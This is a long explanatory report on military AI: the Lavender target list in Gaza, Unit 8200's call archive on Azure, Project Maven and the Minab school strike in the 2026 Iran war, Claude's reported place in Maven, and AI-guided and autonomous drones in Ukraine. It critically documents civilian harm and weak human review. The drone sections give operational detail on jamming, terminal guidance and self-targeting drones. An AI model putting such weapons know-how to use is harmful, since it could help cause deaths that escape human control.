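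At its peak the list had 37,000 names. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly listening to a voice to check that the target was a man. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when a target came home, and the army usually bombed the house at night, with the family inside. Officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant, and several times accepted more than 100 to kill a battalion or brigade commander. A separate system, the Gospel, marked buildings as targets.

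The 10 percent error rate is the share of Lavender's list that was wrong, while SKYNET's false-alarm rate is the share of innocent phones it flagged. If the 10 percent held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants. They would make up roughly 0.16 percent of Gaza's 2.3 million people, close to SKYNET's false-alarm rate of 0.18 percent. Yet nine out of ten names on Lavender's list would be right, compared with perhaps one in 200 on SKYNET's. Militants were far more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan, so Lavender could have produced a more accurate list without being any better at telling targets from other people.

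### Which numbers the army chose

Most of the reported figures depended on orders at least as much as on software.

| Reported figure | What determined it |
|---|---|
| 37,000 people marked | The program's ratings, the cut-off, and the army's definition of a militant |
| 10 percent wrong | The data and the program, but also the cut-off and the examples used for training |
| 20 seconds of review | The army's orders and staffing |
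| 15 or 20 civilians per junior militant | The army's orders |
| More than 100 civilians per commander | The army's orders, case by case |

B. told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". This made the list longer, and at times it included police officers and civil defence workers. The 90 percent accuracy figure came from a sample taken at one time, so it is very unlikely to have held as the threshold fell. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had also used employees of Gaza's internal security ministry as examples of militants. He objected that this taught the program to look for people with civilian habits. If the officers who checked the sample used an equally loose definition of a militant, the true error rate was above 10 percent from the start.

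The length of each review depended on how much staff time the army was willing to commit. At 20 seconds per name, one person could check the whole list in about 206 hours. At ten minutes per name, it would have taken about 6,200 hours, or eight working days for a hundred officers. Ten minutes might not have been enough to establish who had which phone, but it would have let reviewers do more than listen for a man's voice. One officer defended the short check by saying that a junior militant did not justify the manpower. Others said the army used unguided bombs on such men for a similar reason, because precise ones were expensive and scarce.

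The limit on civilian deaths changed fastest. B. said it was 15 at first, fell to five after a week, and then rose again because five made it hard to bomb a house when the whole family was home. No improvement or fault in a program explains those changes. Several officers said the army had previously accepted no civilian deaths when it killed low-ranking militants. The American general Peter Gersten said the limit in the campaign against Islamic State was typically zero for a low-level commander, and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission.

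B. also made the best case for the system, saying he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a fair argument for letting a program rank people. But the people who set the ceilings on civilian deaths were grieving too, and all six officers said the attack of 7 October had strongly influenced how many the army would accept.

### The Israeli military's account

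The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject most of this account. In a statement, they deny using any AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". They describe Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups, not a list of people the army may attack. They also say analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in the IDF's own, stricter directives.

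*Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), published by The Guardian, begins by calling some of the claims "baseless in fact" and attributing others to a flawed understanding of IDF directives and the law. The IDF says commanders weigh the military advantage against the expected civilian harm for each target individually, never by category, and do not strike if the harm would be excessive. It asks that those decisions be judged by what commanders knew beforehand, not by the results. It says that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets, that its legal policy did not change during the war, and that it investigates exceptional incidents. It also says that most of its munitions are precision-guided and that trained pilots drop the others at a release point computed by the aircraft. It accuses Hamas of placing fighters and weapons in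 homes, hospitals, mosques and schools, and "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Some of this is compatible with the officers' testimony, since an army can have a directive that requires independent checks and still spend only 20 seconds on each one. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not seem to deny producing targets with digital tools on a large scale. The IDF's statement gives no figures for review times or limits on civilian deaths, which would have been the most direct answer.

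The army's denial that any program predicts who is a militant is harder to accept, because the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described what sounds very much like a scoring system in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. He said the system learned from lists of known militants, found others like them, and had identified Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he told the audience, adding that people make the final decisions.

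Much of what is public about Lavender still comes from six officers, who are anonymous and do not agree on everything. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came two weeks into the war. Another said the high ceilings applied for most of his service. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

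By April 2024, they said, the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets, partly because of American pressure. They also mentioned that the army wanted to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah, and that most of Gaza's homes were already damaged or destroyed.

### Microsoft and the archive of calls

Such systems need a large supply of intercepted communications. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had been storing Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. *Microsoft Removes Israel General Manager After Azure Stored 200 Million Hours* (Tech Times, 2026) traces the arrangement to a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander. By July 2025 the unit had about 11,500 terabytes on Azure, mostly in the Netherlands, enough for about 200 million hours of audio. Microsoft says Nadella did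 not know that the unit meant to store civilians' calls.

Unlike SKYNET's metadata, these recordings let officers play back what people had said. TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services* reports that, according to intelligence sources, the calls had helped guide air strikes and had also been used for blackmail and detentions. Nobody appears to have shown publicly that Lavender drew on this archive.

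When Microsoft opened a formal review in August 2025, it pointed out that its terms of service already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians (Microsoft, 2025). But it could not see whether its customer was following that rule, because it had promised not to look at customers' data. On 25 September, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Smith (2025), announced that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He thanked the Guardian for information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself. Staff had been protesting for months, and Microsoft had fired at least two of them. Anthropic later refused in advance to let the Pentagon use its model for domestic surveillance.

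The withdrawal probably did little to reduce the surveillance. Israel had moved the data out of the European Union soon after the August report and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, according to Reporter.gr's *Η Microsoft διέκοψε την πρόσβαση του Ισραήλ σε υπηρεσίες cloud*, a Greek summary of the Guardian's reporting. The unit lost some tools and had to move its data. In June 2026, Microsoft confirmed in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* that it still sells the defence ministry software, cloud services and AI, including translation. Its lawyers found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account but never examined the stored data, so their inquiry could not establish how the army had used the calls.

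It had more effect inside the company. The head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary left in May 2026, reportedly along with several other managers. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the inquiry looked at whether employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between Microsoft and the army, and that several people managing Unit 8200's projects had served in the unit or were its reservists. Microsoft now promises stricter checks before it signs national-security contracts, clearer rules for employees with foreign security clearances, and an anonymous channel for complaints.

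None of this binds Microsoft's competitors. Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government's cloud programme, Nimbus, which Microsoft is not part of (The Decoder, *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use*, 2026). The American digital-rights group EFF asked Google and Amazon how they were keeping their human-rights promises. Google gave no substantive answer, and Amazon did not acknowledge the request.

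## Project Maven, from sorting drone video to the 2026 war on Iran

In 2018, protests by Google's staff led the company to give up its Pentagon contract for Project Maven, which began as software for finding objects in drone video. Maven continued without Google, and by 2026 it had become the Pentagon's main AI targeting software. In the war on Iran, it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in a day. One of that day's strikes destroyed a primary school and killed about 120 children.

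### Sorting the video

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created Project Maven with a memo on 26 April 2017. According to SD Québec's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018), he wanted the Pentagon to benefit from advances in data processing that technology companies were already using. He was also worried about China's military use of AI. Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, led the project under Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan.

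Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Satellites also produced more images than analysts could review. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images.

Maven's first software used object detection to deal with this. People drew a box around each truck, building or person in still frames and labelled it. They had labelled 150,000 images by December 2017, and the collection later grew to at least 4 million. In training, the program predicts boxes and labels for a frame, compares them with the human ones, and adjusts its internal settings to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, it can mark objects in video that nobody has labelled. It also gives each box a score,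 and the developers choose the minimum score a box needs to appear. That choice involves the same trade-off as the cut-off in the white van example.

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 percent, which is good enough to tell an analyst where to look but not to decide what to bomb. Soldiers interviewed for *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) said that a detection program had performed worse when the weather changed, and that they had worked with the developers to improve it.

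Even a correct detection does not reveal who is in a vehicle. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, American observers watching his compound missed a vehicle about 300 metres away. Maven detected it, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). Helicopters killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

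Shabibi argues that no evidence supports the common claim that Maven made strikes more accurate or reduced harm to civilians. The rise in deaths reported in the article's title is weaker evidence that Maven made things worse, because heavier bombing could have caused the same rise.

### Google leaves and Palantir takes over

Google's contract was small, worth an estimated $9 million. Within a year of Work's memo, news of the contract had spread through the company and then to the press. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

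Palantir, which specialises in combining data from many sources, took over and has been Maven's main industrial partner ever since. At least 20 other software and AI companies also contributed. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract from $480 million to $1.3 billion.

The protest kept Google out of this work for several years, but it probably did little to slow Maven, because other companies wanted the business. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. CSIS reports that it has since agreed to supply its technology for the Pentagon's classified networks.

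### From detection to strike

The targeting software, Maven Smart System, was developed through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, ran the exercises with the developers on a 90-day cycle. Soldiers tried each new version, first in simulations and eventually with live fire at practice targets.

By 2024 the version of Maven at Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data, including drone video, radar, satellite pictures and intercepted signals. Cukor has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling the data. Maven shows it on one map, proposes targets and recommends weapons for them. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS puts the number at perhaps 80,000 a year later, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that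 it doubles every six months.

Suppose a drone films a truck that carries a rocket launcher. The work then goes roughly as follows:

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Draws a yellow box around the truck and labels it | An analyst confirms or rejects the label |
| Checking | Shows other sensor data, friendly forces and protected sites nearby | Staff decide whether the truck is a valid, lawful target |
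| Ranking | Places the truck in a list of targets | Staff change the order or remove the truck |
| Choice of weapon | Ranks the available aircraft or guns by time to strike, distance and fuel | An operator picks one |
| Approval | Sends the request up the chain of command | A commander approves or refuses |
| Strike | Passes the order to the firing unit | The crew fires |
| Assessment | Shows video of the result and stores the report | Analysts judge the damage |

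Maven is therefore a decision-support system with a human in the loop. The commander gives the decisive approval after several other people have accepted the software's proposals, and relies on those people having checked them. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that staff used to do this work in "about eight or nine systems", moving detections between them by hand. This was slow, but it gave people more chances to recheck a target.

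The military uses a different process to attack buildings it selected long in advance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it in six steps, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, with a separate no-strike list of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets to munitions. A lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners turn the result into a war plan, and operations staff issue the orders. A building can stay in the database for years before anyone attacks it, so its record may be out of date even if every later step goes as intended.

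### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's efficiency comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco, who interviewed participants and attended an exercise, found that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Many regard that earlier cell as the most efficient in American military history.

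This is an impressive saving, but the 20 people were working in exercises, where mistakes kill nobody and the enemy does not hide among civilians. Twenty years of improvements in sensors and networks probably also explain some of the difference. The comparison measures only how efficiently a cell handles targets, not how often it picks the wrong ones.

Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people split that work equally, with one person per decision, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. An anonymous intelligence official claims that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models multiplied that speed by five. No published test seems to support either speedup.

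### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, on average one every 86 seconds, though this rate does not show how long officers spent considering each target. Israel's military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" finding sites and building target lists, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). During the planning, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Many of the locations came from Israeli intelligence.

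Maven's effect on the number of strikes is uncertain. CSIS describes the scale of the first day's strikes as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Experts cited by RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, put it at only about twice that of the 2003 "shock and awe" assault on Iraq, which the Pentagon carried out without Maven. The two comparisons would be easier to reconcile if Maven mainly reduced the staff and time needed to prepare a strike.

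American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The average was about 340 a day, a third of the opening rate. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Maven could rank sites by priority, but leaders had to judge whether hitting thousands of them would make Iran give in.

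### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Teachers had heard about bombs falling on Tehran and were calling parents to collect their children. Airwars, a group in London that tracks civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers.

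The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Satellite pictures show that by 2016 a fence stood between the two and they had separate entrances. A picture from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch.

There is strong evidence that the United States carried out the strike. A video shows a missile hitting a building near the school. Eight munitions experts identified it as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which neither Iran nor Israel has. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that a preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible. According to the article, CENTCOM officers worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President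 Trump said in June that he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us."

The outdated data is also well documented, although most of the detail comes from anonymous officials. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. But the tool was not connected to the official target database, a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The database continued to list the site as military, and its automated replacement was years behind schedule.

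### Ignored warnings and trust in the software

In July CNN reported a more serious allegation. Three people familiar with the decisions said that the targeting systems had marked some Iranian records as old and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, from Straight Arrow News, recounts that two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, according to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first. If so many records were old, commanders may have seen the warnings so often that they stopped paying attention, but they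 could have postponed the strikes on fixed sites until somebody had checked the records.

Bloomberg reported in September that some CENTCOM staff had relied too much on Maven. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, they expected it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and it was unclear why. This is somewhat at odds with CNN's account, since people who had seen a warning that a record was old did not need Maven to discover it. Perhaps different people saw different parts of the system.

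Palantir replied, NDTV reports, that it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. No public evidence suggests that Maven malfunctioned, but software can work as its contract requires while its users believe it does more. Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly changed Maven so that it rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. If Palantir could add this check in a few months, the Pentagon could probably have had it before the war.

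Others blame people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former officers and people familiar with the campaign believed the compound was almost certainly a planned target, which analysts had selected from intelligence and satellite pictures. The existing AI tools were mostly for finding unknown or moving targets. Comparing old and new satellite pictures by computer, or even searching the internet, might have revealed the school. More AI would plausibly have helped, and the same kind of mistake happened before Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because the military's databases did not show that the embassy had moved to that site.

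Old data does not entirely clear the software of blame, because the Pentagon had bought Maven to process targets faster. Defense One concludes that the system let targets move through the process faster than people could validate them. One person familiar with targeting told the Washington Post that the number of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts responsible for keeping the records current. In the white van example, the officer had forty seconds because the van was about to reach a tunnel. There was no such deadline for the school, because a building cannot move and the United States had chosen when to start the war.

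Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm staff, whose job was to prevent such mistakes, by about 90 percent. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office's work on updating the no-strike lists, which he said everyone there knew were out of date. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The rules did not require that review or target vetting, a check on the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether CENTCOM vetted the Minab site.

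These staffing levels and optional checks reflect how much money and time the government was willing to spend to avoid killing civilians. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces don't get AI features that would prevent such harm because they rarely ask for them.

### What Claude did

Maven used Anthropic's Claude as its language model during the opening attack, although Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. Palantir's software lets users question the model in ordinary language, have it summarise documents, and build assistants for particular jobs. Language models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections.

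Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Washington Post was more careful, attributing the suggestions to Maven and saying that pairing it with Claude had sped up the campaign. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helps coordinate other parts of the system and does not directly recommend targets. This description is more convincing because Maven could already combine data and assess damage before it had a language model. Five days into the war, the Pentagon had not explained how it was using Claude, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026).

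No public evidence connects Claude to the record of the Minab school. Chennamkulath (2026) points out in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the reporting also does not show that any AI system chose the school independently. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had entered the site into Maven with its old classification and that it came out among the recommended targets for the first day. If that is right, the mistake was already in the data, whether or not AI raised the school's priority.

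### The unreleased inquiry

More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Hegseth on 12 March to ask what part AI had played. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly, citing its investigation. Investigators gave their findings to CENTCOM in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, a California television station. An official blamed the delay since then on the need to examine failures going back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) published a letter asking Hegseth about the school's inclusion on lists of "verified targets".

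Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. A UN investigation found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon's findings could show whether anyone vetted the target, which warnings appeared and what Maven displayed to the people who approved the strike. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, almost nine months after the attack. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon admitted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

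## Drones in the Ukraine war: how jamming rewards autonomy

A drone pilot in Ukraine may have half a minute to pick a target, whereas the officers who approved the strike on the school at Minab had no deadline. The pilot also often loses contact with the drone before it hits. The Russian and Ukrainian armies have responded by fitting drones with cheap computers that can finish an attack without the pilot, and both have begun testing drones that choose their own targets.

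### How a jammer cuts the link

Much of the fighting now depends on the first-person-view drone, or FPV, a small aircraft that carries explosives. The pilot watches live video from its camera and steers it into the target by radio. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, and if the noise is strong enough, the drone can't pick out the pilot's commands.

Radio signals weaken roughly with the square of the distance, which favours whoever is closer. If the pilot is 5 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is on a truck 200 metres ahead of it, the jammer is 25 times closer and its signal reaches the drone about 625 times stronger than the pilot's. Portable Russian jammers protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on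 dozens of interviews. Ukraine's jammers often interfere with its own drones too.

A drone can also lose its link to the pilot without being jammed. A drone that dives behind a hill loses its line of sight to the pilot. The Hornet communicates through Starlink satellites and can lose contact with them in a steep descent, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, published in August 2026.

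At 20 metres per second, a drone takes about twelve seconds to cross the last 250 metres. In that time a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour moves about 140 metres, so a drone that flew straight on would probably miss it.

### From lock to impact

Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon through the last stretch of its flight. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a terminal guidance module, consisting of a camera and a small computer board, for about $50 to $100.

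CSIS describes how pilots use another common system, the VGI-9. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission, so that Russian soldiers who capture the drone can't use its targeting function. During the flight, the screen shows how strong the interference is. If jamming starts early, a cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot then searches the video for a target, such as a truck, and activates the lock, and the software takes over the flying. In The Fourth Law's version, one algorithm tracks the truck from frame to frame, another controls the flight, and a neural network keeps correcting the truck's outline.

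If the pilot locks on to a truck from 600 metres away, the drone is thirty seconds from impact. For about the first eighteen seconds, the pilot can watch the truck, nudge the drone towards a weak spot or override the software. Then the drone enters the jammed zone, and the software steers without the pilot.

The pilot therefore gives up steering when the drone locks on to its target, and can no longer call off the attack after the link fails. If the truck's crew climb out to surrender during the last twelve seconds, or a civilian car pulls up beside them, nobody can stop the strike. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the drone would still count as semi-autonomous because a person selected the individual target. Fire-and-forget missiles have worked much the same way for decades, but they cost far more.

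The software used to recognise targets from about 300 metres away, barely outside the jammer's reach. By early 2025 that distance averaged 1 kilometre in combat, which gives the pilot time to lock on before the jamming starts.

### Hit rates, costs and numbers

CSIS reported in 2025 that guidance raised the hit rate from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so a target might take one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures come from soldiers and from manufacturers with a product to sell. Highly skilled pilots hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time without guidance, and the army may have given the first modules to its better units, so the true gain could be much smaller. But it would not have to be large to justify the module. The table assumes that a plain drone costs $500 and the module $100.

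| | No guidance | Guidance as reported | Guidance with a small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one drone | $500 | $600 | $600 |
| Hit rate | 15% | 75% | 20% |
| Drones per hit | 6.7 | 1.3 | 5 |
| Cost per hit | $3,300 | $800 | $3,000 |

The module pays for itself once the hit rate passes 18 percent. It also shortens training, because soldiers can learn to use such systems in half an hour to a day.

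In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry published the results of its first large test of automatic guidance with uniform rules. According to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, from the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and strike it without the pilot touching the controls. Each company had three attempts and needed two hits, and six of the seven passed. A drone that hits half the time would pass half the time, so one company's result is weak evidence. But if all seven products had been that unreliable, the chance of six or more passing would have been only about 6 percent. The technology evidently works on a test range, where drones face no enemy fire.

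Ukraine began buying AI-enhanced drones in 2024 with an order for 10,000, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it bought that year. In March 2025 Breaking Defense reported an estimate by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS that the army wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones bought that year, or about a million. It is unclear whether the army achieved this. The ministry said in September 2026 that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, but it gave no starting number, so the increase could represent a few hundred hits or many thousands.

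Ukraine's government now wants computer vision on every drone at the front, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* (June 2026). A serviceman and former member of parliament said in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) that the country planned to build 8 to 9 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2026. At The Fourth Law's prices, modules for 8 million drones would cost $400 million to $800 million.

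Russia faces the same problem because Ukraine also jams satellite navigation and radio links. Russia's V2U attack drone compares live camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, which Ukrainian intelligence interprets as a way to rely less on GPS, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Russian FPVs can also pursue a target after an operator has chosen it, a researcher at the Institute for the Study of War said in Euromaidan Press' April 2026 article *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Russia does not seem to have published hit rates for these FPVs.

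### The fibre-optic alternative

A drone can also avoid jamming by not using radio. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a hair-thin glass cable from a spool as it flies, and the cable carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. A jammer has no radio link to interrupt, so the pilot can steer, and change their mind, until impact. Both sides use these drones, and Euromaidan Press counts them among the technologies that Russia has scaled up fastest.

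The spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives, and the cable limits the range and can snag or break. Better radios are another way to keep the pilot in control. LB.ua's *Міноборони протестувало нове покоління FPV-дронів* (2026) reports that the ministry also tested FPVs from eight manufacturers, which flew up to 25 kilometres and hit targets under several kinds of jamming, though only some completed every task.

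Jamming alone therefore does not force an army to give up human control. But a fibre-optic drone still occupies one skilled pilot for the whole flight, and Ukraine is short of pilots. Russian forces, including a specialised unit called Rubicon, hunt them. Autonomy could let one person direct several attacks from farther away, which would be an advantage even without jamming.

### Turning combat footage into software

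A guidance module has to recognise a tank from above, in snow, under a net or half behind a tree. Ukraine's forces film such scenes every day, and much of the footage goes into DELTA, the army's battle-management system. People label the objects in selected frames, as they did for Project Maven. Developers then train a model on the frames and compress it to run on a small, cheap computer such as a Raspberry Pi. Footage from new combat flights shows what the model missed, and developers can add it to the next round of training.

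They have to keep doing this because the enemy adapts. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, Russian crews put tyres and fresh paint on their planes to confuse image-matching software.

The models still miss many targets. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that the ministry says its systems analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. That percentage can only cover targets that somebody eventually found, and it leaves out false alarms.

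In March 2026 Ukraine's cabinet approved a scheme to let companies and foreign partners train models on combat data. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said Ukraine had to "defeat Russia in every technological cycle", according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI*. The main platform, Avengers Labs, holds 5 million labelled frames, according to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, runs on Palantir's software and started with images of drones in flight, for companies that build interceptors. More than 100 Ukrainian companies use it.

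Foreign companies get access to Avengers Labs only if Ukraine receives the models they train there, according to Kramer (2026), in *Enter the killer robots*, a New York Times article. Germany signed a data agreement in April 2026, and in August Britain became the first foreign country to gain access to Avengers Labs itself. Britain's defence ministry then invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the companies will see anonymised data, released after a delay, and can't download it.

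These rules protect Ukrainian soldiers but do little to restrict what the resulting software is used for. One British pilot project combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor. It will first be used to protect a British defence site from "protestors and hostile actors", according to *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

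### Drones that choose their own targets

A drone that searches for its own target can use the same camera and computer as one with a target lock, but it runs different software.

The best-documented case is a Russian strike on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya, a small drone that resembles a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), Ukrainian officers and drone experts say operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and choose its exact target there, probably propane tanks.

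Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, and that it had no antenna for reaching an operator. It carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American chip company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. The computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could view its stored terrain images and its code, which they said showed what kinds of object the drone would attack.

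This is good evidence that nobody was flying the drone. The evidence that it could choose a target comes mainly from its code, because a drone that used terrain images to reach fixed coordinates would also have a camera, a computer and no antenna. The public has only Ukrainian officials' description of that code. Reporters photographed the computers in two other recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. The fatal drone also hit a wall on its way to the station, so it may have killed three people before it selected a target.

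It was probably not an isolated experiment. Ukrainian officials say Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Three days before the deaths, a Ukrainian specialist known as Flash said Russia was using autonomous Molniyas there on a large scale (DSnews.ua, 2026).

Ukraine has tested such weapons as well. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), Fedorov described a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot. He said Ukraine had tried it in strikes on occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. Officially, Ukraine fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets without a person, and at the UN it has supported resolutions on the human role in the use of force. But using the drone in strikes on real targets, even as a test, comes close to fielding it.

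Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that in 2024 ten drones in a "Terminator mode" cut their links near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. "Everything it sees will be killed", he said of the mode, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and he is the only source for the story.

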